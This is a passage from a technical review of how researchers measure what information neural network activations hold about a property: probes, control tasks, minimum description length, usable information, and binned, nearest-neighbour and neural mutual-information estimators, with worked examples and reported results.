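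A useful control task preserves any shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the paper trains control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than these controls in all 50 comparisons at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks more loosely as random labels assigned to inputs. If every input gets an independent random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out data, so selectivity is the probe's accuracy above chance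 on the real task.

Control tasks detect memorisation, but they can miss a probe that computes the property from a rule. In the product example, four hidden units are enough to compute the label from the two coordinates. A probe that small cannot store arbitrary tags for thousands of words, so its selectivity could be high even if the network had never combined the coordinates. A counting argument in *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) has the same limitation. If a probe's weights hold P bits, its predictions carry at most P bits about labels that are independent of the activations. For 4,097 weights of 16 bits each, P is 65,552, so training accuracy on a million random binary labels cannot exceed about 65%. Higher accuracy would show that the activations carry information about the labels, but the probe could still have computed the labels from that information.

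### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probe architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. They divide the n labelled inputs into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_B = n, and proceed as follows:

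1. The sender transmits the first block with a uniform code, which costs log₂K bits per label for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They repeat the training and encoding until the receiver has every label.

The total is the online code length:

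L = t₁ log₂K − Σ_{i=1}^{B−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice. The analyst trains B − 1 probes on growing portions of the data and adds up their losses on the blocks that follow. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, which took ten probes. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

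They applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A uniform code for all the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
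| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. An embedding does not reflect context, so the probe cannot tell from it whether *love* is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, whereas the control task gives *love* the same tag everywhere. Yet the code for the real tags was much shorter, because the probe could learn them from fewer examples. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the embeddings. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten, but the higher accuracy in only two.

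They also tested a variational code, which explicitly includes the description length of the probe's weights. Its total length is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the trained weights and a prior chosen in advance. Training the probe to minimize this total prunes units that add more to the length than they save in encoding the labels. The probes for real tags kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, and those for control tags kept 137 to 481. The two codes ranked the layers in the same order.

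Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones better than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% when Voita and Titov replaced the weights above the embeddings with random ones. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The embeddings alone needed 462 kilobits, so the trained layer saved 270 kilobits, and random mixing of neighbouring words saved 168. Part of what makes a property easy to extract can therefore come from the architecture.

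### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the probe into the definition of information. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f assigns probabilities f(y|h) to the labels, and can also make a prediction f(y|∅) without seeing any activations. With S again standing for entropy, they define

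S_V(Y|H) = inf_{f∈V} E[−ln f(Y|H)]

S_V(Y) = inf_{f∈V} E[−ln f(Y|∅)]

I_V(H→Y) = S_V(Y) − S_V(Y|H)

where inf means the lowest expected loss that members of the family can reach or approach. The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. The family must include predictors that ignore the activations, which ensures that usable information is never negative. It is zero if H and Y are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with normal errors of a fixed size, it equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that the regression explains.

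The term S_V(Y) sets the baseline. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows why this baseline matters. The paper trained probes to predict which of five ingredients a language model would avoid in a dish. Guessing from how often the model avoided each ingredient overall, without using activations, was right 77.4% of the time. The best probes did only modestly better.

For a categorical label, subtracting a logistic probe's expected test loss from S(Y) gives a lower bound on both MI and linear usable information. The bound on usable information is usually tighter, because the trained probe only has to match the best logistic regression. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information converge if the family is simple enough. Their guarantee for linear regression does not depend on the width d, but it is loose. With 10,000 samples, activations and labels of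 length at most 1, and weights bounded in the same way, it only limits the error to about 0.3 nats with 90% confidence.

Processing can increase usable information but, by the data-processing inequality, cannot increase MI. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from it, so decryption adds no MI, but a reader without that power can use only the decrypted version. The product example works the same way. Logistic regression on the two coordinates does no better than guessing, so the linear usable information is zero. If the next layer computes their product and stores it as a new coordinate, that computation raises the linear usable information to 0.693 nats, while the MI is 0.693 nats throughout.

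A value of zero means only that the chosen family cannot use the information. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family of neural networks, but other families could often still recover it.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question that control tasks try to answer. In their framework, if a probe learns to predict a property from the activations, the activations contain information about that property, and restricting the probe only worsens the estimate of mutual information. They also object to the control tasks themselves. A lookup table with no trained weights solves these tasks as well as any probe can, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

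Their main argument uses the data-processing inequality twice. Let X be the input text and H the activations at all its positions. Because H is a function of X, I(H; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Y). If no two texts produce the same activations, X is also a function of H, so I(X; Y) cannot exceed I(H; Y) and the two are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two texts share the same activations, on the grounds that there are only countably many texts, while vectors range over a continuum. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that this almost surely holds for transformer language models, both at random initialisation and after training. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal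 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with finite precision.

The proof covers even the final layer's vector at the last token. If the text determines whether a prompt is harmful, that single vector contains all the information about harmfulness, and so does the corresponding vector in an untrained network. MI therefore can't rank whole layers or networks, because it is the same for all of them. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that probing with perfect probes would produce findings about language but none about the representations.

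Ease of extraction can still be meaningful under this argument. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) starts from the same split of a probe's expected loss into the conditional entropy S(Y|H) and the mismatch between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities. If every layer preserves the text, S(Y|H) is the same at every layer, so any difference in loss must come from the mismatch, which depends on how well the probe can exploit each layer's format. This makes the mismatch useful for comparing layers, even though it is an error to minimise when estimating MI.

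The mismatch was large in Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments. They compared multilingual BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But in six of 11 languages, the estimated information was no higher for BERT, even though the team picked the best of 50 nonlinear probes each time. In Turkish, the test loss was 0.36 bits per word with BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits with fastText's. Apart from sampling error, the best probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits of information per word. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously.

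### Two layers with equal mutual information

A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a set of 10,000 labelled tokens contains 1,000 words, half nouns and half verbs, each occurring ten times. In layer A, a word's vector has 1,000 coordinates, with a 1 in the word's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. In layer B, the vector is (1, 0) for every noun and (0, 1) for every verb. The vector determines the label in both layers, so each layer has an MI of 1 bit with the label.

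Let the probe be a table that keeps separate counts for each distinct vector. If it has seen a vector k times, always with the same label, it gives that label a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2). With retraining after every token, the first m occurrences of one vector cost

−Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} log₂( (k+1)/(k+2) ) = log₂(m + 1) bits

because neighbouring factors cancel. In layer A, 1,000 vectors occur ten times each, and the code length is 1,000 × log₂11 = 3,459 bits. In layer B, two vectors occur 5,000 times each, and the code length is 2 × log₂5,001, or about 25 bits.

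| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | How much could an unrestricted predictor learn about the label? |
| Accuracy on new tokens | 100% | 100% | How often is this trained probe right? |
| Selectivity | 0 points | about 48 points | How much better does the probe do on the real labels than on arbitrary labels for the same words? |
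| Linear usable information | 1 bit | 1 bit | How much could the best linear predictor learn about the label? |
| Online code length | 3,459 bits | 25 bits | How many bits do the labels cost while the probe is still learning? |
| Tokens needed for a loss of 0.1 bits | 13,000 | 26 | How many labelled examples does the probe need? |

The last row is the ε sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples with which a learning procedure reaches a chosen loss ε. It comes from *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020).

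Linear usable information does not distinguish the layers because it measures how well the best linear predictor performs, regardless of how many labels are needed to find it. It would distinguish them if layer A stored each word as a single number, with nouns and verbs in random order along the number line, because layer A's linear usable information would then be close to zero, although the MI would still be 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same pattern for highly nonlinear encodings.

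Code length depends on the size of the dataset. With a million tokens from the same 1,000 words, the totals for the two layers are 9,967 and 38 bits, both less than 0.01 bits per label. The saving per label therefore approaches the MI of 1 bit in both layers. Code lengths are comparable only when they are computed on the same labelled data with the same sequence of blocks.

### Reading probe scores as usable information

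Many researchers still treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how strongly a layer encodes a property. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of a viewer turning in steps of 90 degrees, and trained linear probes to predict which way the viewer ends up facing. In vision-language models, accuracy rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the later ones. The text determines the final direction, so if the network preserves its input, the direction can still be recovered from the last layer's vector. The later layers make it harder for a linear probe to extract. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusions with nonlinear probes in preliminary tests. They suggest that the later layers shift from tracking the direction to choosing an answer.

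Conclusions can depend on the choice of V, so it helps to vary V. *Pareto Probing* (2020) trains probes of different complexity and keeps those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form a curve of the best accuracy at each level of complexity. One representation is clearly better than another if its curve is higher everywhere. The paper also summarises a curve by the area beneath it, which requires an upper limit on complexity.

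Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, apply a similar check to image classifiers. They measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a convolutional layer's input patch from that layer's output, scored by R² on held-out images. They interpret the score as a form of usable information, not as an estimate of MI. In small examples where they could calculate the MI exactly, recoverability followed it closely with an optimal decoder (a rank correlation of 0.97) and less closely with a restricted one.

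With a linear decoder, recoverability was nearly perfect at the first layer of seven of the nine classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 at their last layers. To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and measured again. They tested these nine classifiers and four networks trained on smaller image sets. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less of the input than the random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The average difference in R² ranged from −0.103 to +0.039.

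They also tested nonlinear decoders of increasing width against two criteria fixed in advance, and the decoders met neither. Widening the decoder from four to 16 times the width of the layer's output changed R² by less than 0.01 in 63% of cases, short of the required 80%. With shuffled targets, R² stayed below 0.1 in 58% of cases, short of the required 90%. The absolute scores are therefore lower bounds that a stronger decoder could raise. The difference between trained and random weights was more stable. It had the same sign with the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases, and its size typically changed by 0.010. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore treat effects smaller than about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of decoder choice.

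## Estimating mutual information from samples

A probe's test loss gives a lower bound on mutual information (MI), but if the probe is weak, that bound can be far below the true value. Other methods estimate MI directly. They use n pairs of an activation vector H and a label Y to measure how far the joint distribution of H and Y is from the product of their separate distributions, without needing a formula for any of these distributions.

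### Binning

The simplest estimator divides the range of each variable into bins and counts. If n_ab pairs have an activation in bin a and a label in bin b, and n_a and n_b are the totals for each bin, the estimate is

Î = Σ_ab (n_ab/n) ln( n·n_ab / (n_a n_b) )

Two errors pull this estimate in opposite directions. Binning can only lose information, as keeping just the sign of u·h did in the running example. Limited sampling pushes the estimate up, because chance unevenness in the counts looks like dependence. An entropy computed from counts is too low by about (number of bins − 1)/(2n). Inserting this error into I(H; Y) = S(H) + S(Y) − S(H, Y) gives

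bias ≈ (b_H − 1)(b_Y − 1) / (2n)

where b_H and b_Y are the numbers of bins. With 1,000 samples, a binary label and ten bins for one coordinate, the bias is 0.0045 nats. Ten bins for each of two coordinates make 100 bins, and the bias rises to 0.05 nats. For three coordinates the formula gives 0.5 nats, although it is no longer accurate with only one sample per bin.

At width 4,096, even two bins per coordinate make 2^4096 bins, so nearly every sample has its own bin. The estimate for a balanced binary label is then 0.693 nats, even if the labels are assigned at random. In low dimensions, an analyst can subtract the bias, but the result still depends on where the bins are placed. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) notes that many adaptive binning schemes exist and that it is unclear which is least biased.

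### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced bins with distances between samples, which makes the resolution finer wherever samples are dense. Their method applies to continuous properties, such as the year of an event. One version works as follows:

1. For each sample, find its k nearest neighbours, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two samples is the larger of the distance between their activations and the distance between their labels.
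2. Record the largest activation distance and the largest label distance among those k neighbours.
3. Count the samples within that activation distance, whatever their labels (n_h), and the samples within that label distance, whatever their activations (n_y).
4. Average over all n samples:

Î = ψ(k) − 1/k − ⟨ψ(n_h) + ψ(n_y)⟩ + ψ(n)

The angle brackets denote the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which *MIC* (2008) approximates for large x as ln x − 1/(2x). The estimate is therefore roughly the average of ln( k·n / (n_h n_y) ). If H and Y were independent, about n_h n_y / n samples would satisfy both distance limits. Suppose n = 1,000 and k = 3. If n_h = 30 and n_y = 100, we would expect three neighbours under independence, which equals k, so the sample contributes about zero. If n_h = 10 and n_y = 30, we would expect only 0.3 neighbours, so the sample contributes about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

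Kraskov and colleagues count neighbours in H and Y at distances set by the joint space. They do this because the errors would probably not cancel if S(H), S(Y) and S(H, Y) were estimated separately from neighbour distances and then combined, as *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains. In their tests, the estimate for independent variables was zero apart from statistical fluctuations, in every dimension they tried. Gao, Oh and Viswanath later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) that their estimator converges to the true MI as the sample grows.

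Identical vectors are at distance zero from each other, which can bias the estimate badly unless the analyst handles them, for instance by adding a little noise (*Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions*, 2024). Such duplicates are common at a language model's embedding layer, where every occurrence of a token may have the same vector. Categorical labels also produce ties, and *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the method to handle them. A simpler variant, by Ross (2014), finds the distance from each sample to its kth nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the samples of any label within that distance. The estimate is roughly the average log of the ratio of the label's share of those nearby samples to its share of the dataset.

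Nearest neighbours are less informative about the label in high dimensions. In the running example, the squared distance between two activation vectors averages 8,192 if their labels agree and 8,208 if they differ. The squared distances from any one vector to the others have a standard deviation of about 157, roughly ten times that difference. With 1,000 samples, only about 57% of a vector's nearest neighbours share its label, compared with 50% under independence. Ross's estimate would be about ln(0.57/0.5) = 0.13 nats, a fifth of the true 0.63.

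### Neural estimators

Another family of estimators trains a neural network to tell real pairs of activations and labels from mismatched ones. Let T(h, y) be any function that assigns a score to a pair. Researchers call it a critic. Donsker and Varadhan (1983) showed that

I(H; Y) ≥ E_joint[T(H, Y)] − ln E_product[e^T(H, Y)]

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs whose h and y are drawn independently. Let Z be the second average. Then p(h) p(y) e^T(h, y) / Z is a probability density, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true joint density from this one equals the left side of the inequality minus the right. The bound holds because this divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal when T is ln( p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y)) ) plus any constant.

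Belghazi and colleagues (2018) turned this bound into the mutual information neural estimator, or MINE:

1. Take a batch of real pairs, pass each pair through the critic network and average the scores.
2. Shuffle the labels within the batch to imitate independent draws, average e^T over the shuffled pairs and take the logarithm.
3. Adjust the network's weights to increase the first number minus the second, and repeat with new batches.
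4. Compute the same difference on pairs that played no part in training.

The estimate is unstable when the MI is high, because rare pairs dominate the second average. Suppose H and Y both identify the same one of 22,026 equally likely items, so the MI is 10 nats. With the best critic, a shuffled pair has probability 1/22,026 of matching, and a match contributes 22,026 to the average, while every other pair contributes zero. The true average is 1, but a batch of 128 shuffled pairs has a 99.4% chance of containing no match. Its average is then zero, so the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the estimate to plus infinity. A trained critic doesn't produce such extreme scores, but it has a milder form of the same problem. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so the estimate is not a strict lower bound. A variant called SMILE limits the critic's scores to a fixed range, which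 reduces the variance but introduces a bias.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, has lower variance. It scores each activation vector against all B labels in a batch:

Î = ln B + (1/B) Σ_i ln( e^T(h_i, y_i) / Σ_j e^T(h_i, y_j) )

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the correct partner. Since it cannot exceed 1, the estimate cannot exceed ln B, which is 4.85 nats (7 bits) for a batch of 128. Abdelaleem and colleagues applied InfoNCE with this batch size to data with an MI of 8 bits, and the estimate levelled off near 7 bits. Each additional nat multiplies the required batch size by 2.7, so an estimate of 20 nats would require a batch of at least 485 million.

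### Limits on every estimator

Estimating mutual information in high dimension takes a lot of data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that if each coordinate covers a range A and the joint density has details of size a, the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^D, where D is the total number of coordinates in H and Y. For A/a = 3, (A/a)^D is 59,049 at D = 10 and about 3.5 billion at D = 20. Traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions. For densities with only basic smoothness, the error of a typical estimator shrinks like n^(−1/D), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 2^D times as many samples.

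McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method, neural or otherwise, can use n samples to produce a lower bound on MI larger than the order of ln n if the bound must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution.

For example, suppose again that H and Y identify the same item, one of M equally likely items, so the MI is ln M. An analyst has 10,000 pairs and does not know in advance which items can occur. If M is 10^10, the MI is 23 nats, and the chance that any item appears twice in the sample is about 0.5%. If M is 10^100, the MI is 230 nats, and a repeat is practically impossible. In both cases, the analyst almost certainly sees 10,000 different items and cannot tell which M produced them. A method that must be valid 99% of the time for every distribution therefore has to stay at or below 23 nats on almost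 all such samples, even when the true MI is 230 nats. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit by only 4.6 nats.

### When a classifier is enough

Neither this limit nor InfoNCE's ceiling matters much for a label with few values, because the label's low entropy already caps the MI.

The probe bound from the earlier section on training probes is also a special case of the Donsker–Varadhan bound. If the probe assigns probability q(y|h) to label y, the corresponding critic is T(h, y) = ln( q(y|h) / p(y) ). The probabilities q(y|h) sum to 1 over the labels, so the average of e^T over independent pairs is exactly 1 and its logarithm is zero. The bound then reduces to S(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy. Because this logarithm was the unstable term, the analyst needs no shuffled pairs and can put an ordinary standard error on the average loss.

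The bound is tighter if the probe is calibrated, which means that labels it predicts with 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. Suppose a probe for a balanced binary label is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to the label it predicts. Its average loss is 0.47 nats, and the bound is 0.22 nats. Lowering the assigned probability to 90% raises the bound to 0.37 nats without changing any of the predicted labels. An analyst can make this correction by fitting a scale and an offset for the probe's scores on validation data.

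With 1,000 samples from the running example, a difference-of-means probe classifies about 92% of new inputs correctly. After calibration, it gives a bound of about 0.50 nats, compared with 0.13 nats from nearest neighbours. The probe does better because its form matches the data. On the product example, which has only two coordinates, nearest neighbours recover most of the 0.693 nats, while logistic regression recovers none. A classifier is therefore often enough for a low-entropy label, if the analyst also tries nonlinear ones. But no realistic sample size guarantees that any of them will find the dependence. For example, a general-purpose network will probably miss it when the label is the sign of the product of 50 coordinates.

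### Compressing the variables first

For a continuous property, or for the MI between two sets of activations, one can compress both variables to a few dimensions and estimate the MI between the compressed versions. Gowri and colleagues (2024) do this with autoencoders, networks that compress data in a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Compression cannot add MI, but it can remove much of it. Abdelaleem and colleagues report that compressing each variable separately can lose the signal that the two share. Keeping a low-variance direction does little to improve reconstruction, so a compressor trained to reconstruct its input may discard that direction even if the dependence lies there.

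Abdelaleem and colleagues train the compression and the critic together. One network maps the first variable to a vector of k numbers, a second network does the same for the other variable, and the critic's score is the inner product of the two vectors. Their procedure adds several checks:

1. Train the critic while tracking the MI estimate on held-out data. When the held-out estimate peaks, record the estimate on the training data at that point.
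2. Split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part.
3. Increase k until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If they lie on a line, extend it to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If they do not, report that the estimation has failed.

The procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits from only 256 samples when tested on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors with a true MI of 4 bits. Random neural networks generated these vectors from ten shared latent variables. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 latent variables, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 latent variables, that many samples were not enough for a reliable estimate.

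Estimation therefore succeeds when the dependence has a low-dimensional form, k is at least as large as its dimension, and there are enough samples to cover it. Abdelaleem and colleagues derive that the required sample size grows as the square of the latent dimension divided by the MI. At equal MI, ten times as many latent dimensions require about a hundred times as many samples.

Their experiments on images come closer to measuring information about a label. They paired handwritten digits so that the two images shared only the digit's identity, which sets the MI at 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, but estimates from fewer than about 4,000 pairs would be too low. On small colour photographs, estimates from networks trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When the team started from a pretrained image classifier with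 fixed weights, the estimates settled quickly. Activations from a trained network may likewise need fewer samples than raw inputs, if the network represents the property along a few directions.

The checks in this procedure are useful because most neural estimators give no warning when they fail. However, the reported value is computed on the training data, so it is not a lower bound on the mutual information, unlike an estimate from a probe's test loss. The confidence intervals are also reliable only if the straight-line extrapolation is accurate.

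### Pretrained estimators

MINE and InfoNCE train a new critic for every dataset, which becomes slow when an analyst compares dozens of layers and properties. *InfoAtlas* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one large network in advance, which takes a whole dataset of paired samples as input and outputs the weights of a critic in a single pass. That critic scores real and shuffled pairs from the dataset, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula converts the scores into an estimate of mutual information.

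The training data are synthetic. For each dataset, a program mixes up to 60 randomly chosen patterns of dependence, then distorts each variable with a random invertible map, which leaves the MI unchanged. The network accepts up to 20 dimensions per variable and fills any unused ones with independent noise, which also leaves the MI unchanged.

Hu and colleagues compared estimators on eight benchmark problems with known MI, using 5,000 samples and averaging over ten runs. The table gives the results in nats for five of the problems.

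| Problem (dimensions of each variable) | True MI | Nearest neighbours | MINE | InfoNCE | InfoAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise (1) | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.46 |
| Student-t (3) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Spiral (3) | 1.02 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Multivariate normal (5) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Half-cube (5) | 1.02 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
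| Time in seconds | | 0.13 | 25.9 | 67.6 | 0.09 |

InfoAtlas took about 0.3% as long as MINE and its estimates were usually close to the true value, though it was the least accurate of the four methods on the one-dimensional problem. Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimate was already 43% too low on the half-cube problem, where each variable has five dimensions.

Activation vectors usually have far more than 20 dimensions. For such data, Hu and colleagues project both variables onto random low-dimensional subspaces and average the MI estimates, which gives a sliced MI. They used 25 random projections to five dimensions for 512-dimensional vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. The scores clearly separated five levels of added noise, but they do not estimate the full MI.

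### Information about the whole input

Some researchers measure the MI between a layer's activations H and the entire input X, but this can be useless when the network is deterministic. If X is continuous, as idealised images are, and H varies continuously with it, I(X; H) is typically infinite because X determines H exactly. If X is text and different texts always produce different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models, I(X; H) equals the entropy of the text at every layer. For a dataset of 10,000 distinct inputs, I(X; H) is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats at every layer that keeps them distinct, whether or not the network has been trained.

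For continuous data, a finite MI value usually comes from binning the activations or adding noise to them. If a single activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its MI with the input is ln 10 = 2.3 nats with ten bins and 4.6 nats with 100, and it grows without limit as the bins get narrower. Reducing the noise has the same effect. If the activation is normally distributed with variance 1, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives an MI of 2.3 nats, and a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats.

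This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that training has two phases, in which the activations first gain information about the label and then lose irrelevant information about the input. They expected this compression to help the network generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) binned the activations of small networks during training and reported both phases.

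Saxe and colleagues (2018) attributed the compression largely to the networks' activation function, tanh, which flattens near −1 and +1. As the weights grow during training, more activations land in the two outermost bins. If a unit's activations start out evenly spread over 30 bins, their binned entropy is ln 30 = 3.4 nats. If half then move to the lowest bin and half to the highest, the entropy falls to ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Yet tanh is invertible, so the exact activations have lost no information. Networks with ReLU units generally showed no such compression, and some networks generalised well without it. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added noise inside the network to make the MI finite and well defined. They found that the MI fell when the activations of similar inputs gathered into tight clusters, and concluded that binned estimates had been tracking this clustering.

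Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They scale each activation vector to length 1, compare it with a set of random directions and assign it to all of them in proportions that depend on the angles. To estimate the MI with the input token, they take the entropy of the average assignment across all vectors and subtract the entropy of the average assignment across vectors with the same input token. In OLMo2 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout training, the estimated information about the next token rose first, and the estimated information about the input token fell later. A version with 1 billion parameters did not compress information about the input in this way.

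A temperature setting controls how widely each vector spreads over the directions, so it acts as a bin width. The fall is best understood as clustering at the chosen resolution, since each exact vector still determines its input token. Conklin and colleagues use the values only for comparisons on the same data and do not claim to estimate the true entropy. The comparisons may still be informative, since the ratio of output information to input information had a rank correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance across 47 open models.

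In *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, Hu and Príncipe (2026) explicitly add normal noise of variance v to an autoencoder's activations and measure the dependence between the input x and the noisy activations h. Their measure is the average of p(x, h)/(p(x) p(h)) over real pairs. It is related to MI but is not in nats, and it equals 1 when x and h are independent. They approximate the density ratio by a sum of products, each a function of x times a function of h, which avoids the shuffled pairs that MINE uses. During training, the estimates settled when noise was added and grew without bound otherwise.

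The table shows the results for a single activation on two datasets, a pair of interlocking crescents in the plane and images of handwritten digits.

| Noise variance v | Crescents | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 519.7 | 781.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Except at the lowest noise level, the values are almost the same for the two datasets, as a short calculation predicts. For an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a small v, the measure is about 1/(2√(πv)), or 28.2 at v = 10⁻⁴, whatever the input. Explicit noise makes the dependence finite and lets an analyst compare activations at a common noise level, but the measure's value depends mostly on v. Dimension is also a problem for this method. Its sum had 2,000 terms, which caps the measure at 2,000, and Hu and Príncipe vouch for their estimates only when activations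 have at most three dimensions.

None of this affects the MI with a categorical label, which is finite even without noise.

### Estimates as comparative scores

Because absolute values are hard to estimate accurately, many researchers report only comparisons between estimates. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead language models plan. They trained an autoencoder to replace each block of activations with one of a fixed number of codes, then estimated the MI between blocks by counting how often codes occurred together. The estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, and the compression discards detail, so they divided every value by the largest one in the same experiment. Activations computed before the model's answer shared information with distant future tokens when the task required planning, but mainly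 with the next token when the task depended on local syntax. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer this approach to probing because it does not train a model to predict the property, though the learned codes still determine which differences between activations affect the estimate.

Comparisons between mutual information estimates can be as unstable as the estimates themselves. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) used MINE on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, to test whether its later layers keep information about interactions among three or four mutations as well as they keep information about single mutations and pairs. Mutations interact when together they change a protein's function by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The activation vectors had 2,560 dimensions, and there were 7,352 training examples.

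In tests on synthetic data of the same width, MINE ranked weak and strong dependence correctly but underestimated the MI when it was moderate or high. The team therefore treated the estimates as unitless scores. For each set of mutated positions, they divided the score at the last layer by the highest score at any layer. The average ratio was 0.966 for single positions and pairs, and 0.859 for sets of three and four. It looked as if the model gradually lost information about the more complex interactions.

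They then retrained all 1,395 critics with the same code, data and random seeds, and the difference shrank to −0.017. Individual scores moved by 0.081 nats on average and by up to 0.688. Changing only how they formed the mismatched pairs when evaluating the new critics gave differences of −0.011 and +0.015. The first run may have used a different type of graphics processor, but they could not determine how much that contributed. They now regard the question as open and say that several full replications are needed to measure how much the estimates vary from run to run before it can be answered.

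## Kernel and distance measures of dependence

To apply a kernel or distance measure, an analyst computes how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of inputs and how similar the labels are, then checks whether the two similarities vary together. Unlike probes and neural estimators of mutual information, these measures need no training, so random starting weights cannot affect the result. They detect dependence but do not estimate mutual information, and their values are not in nats.

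### Formulas

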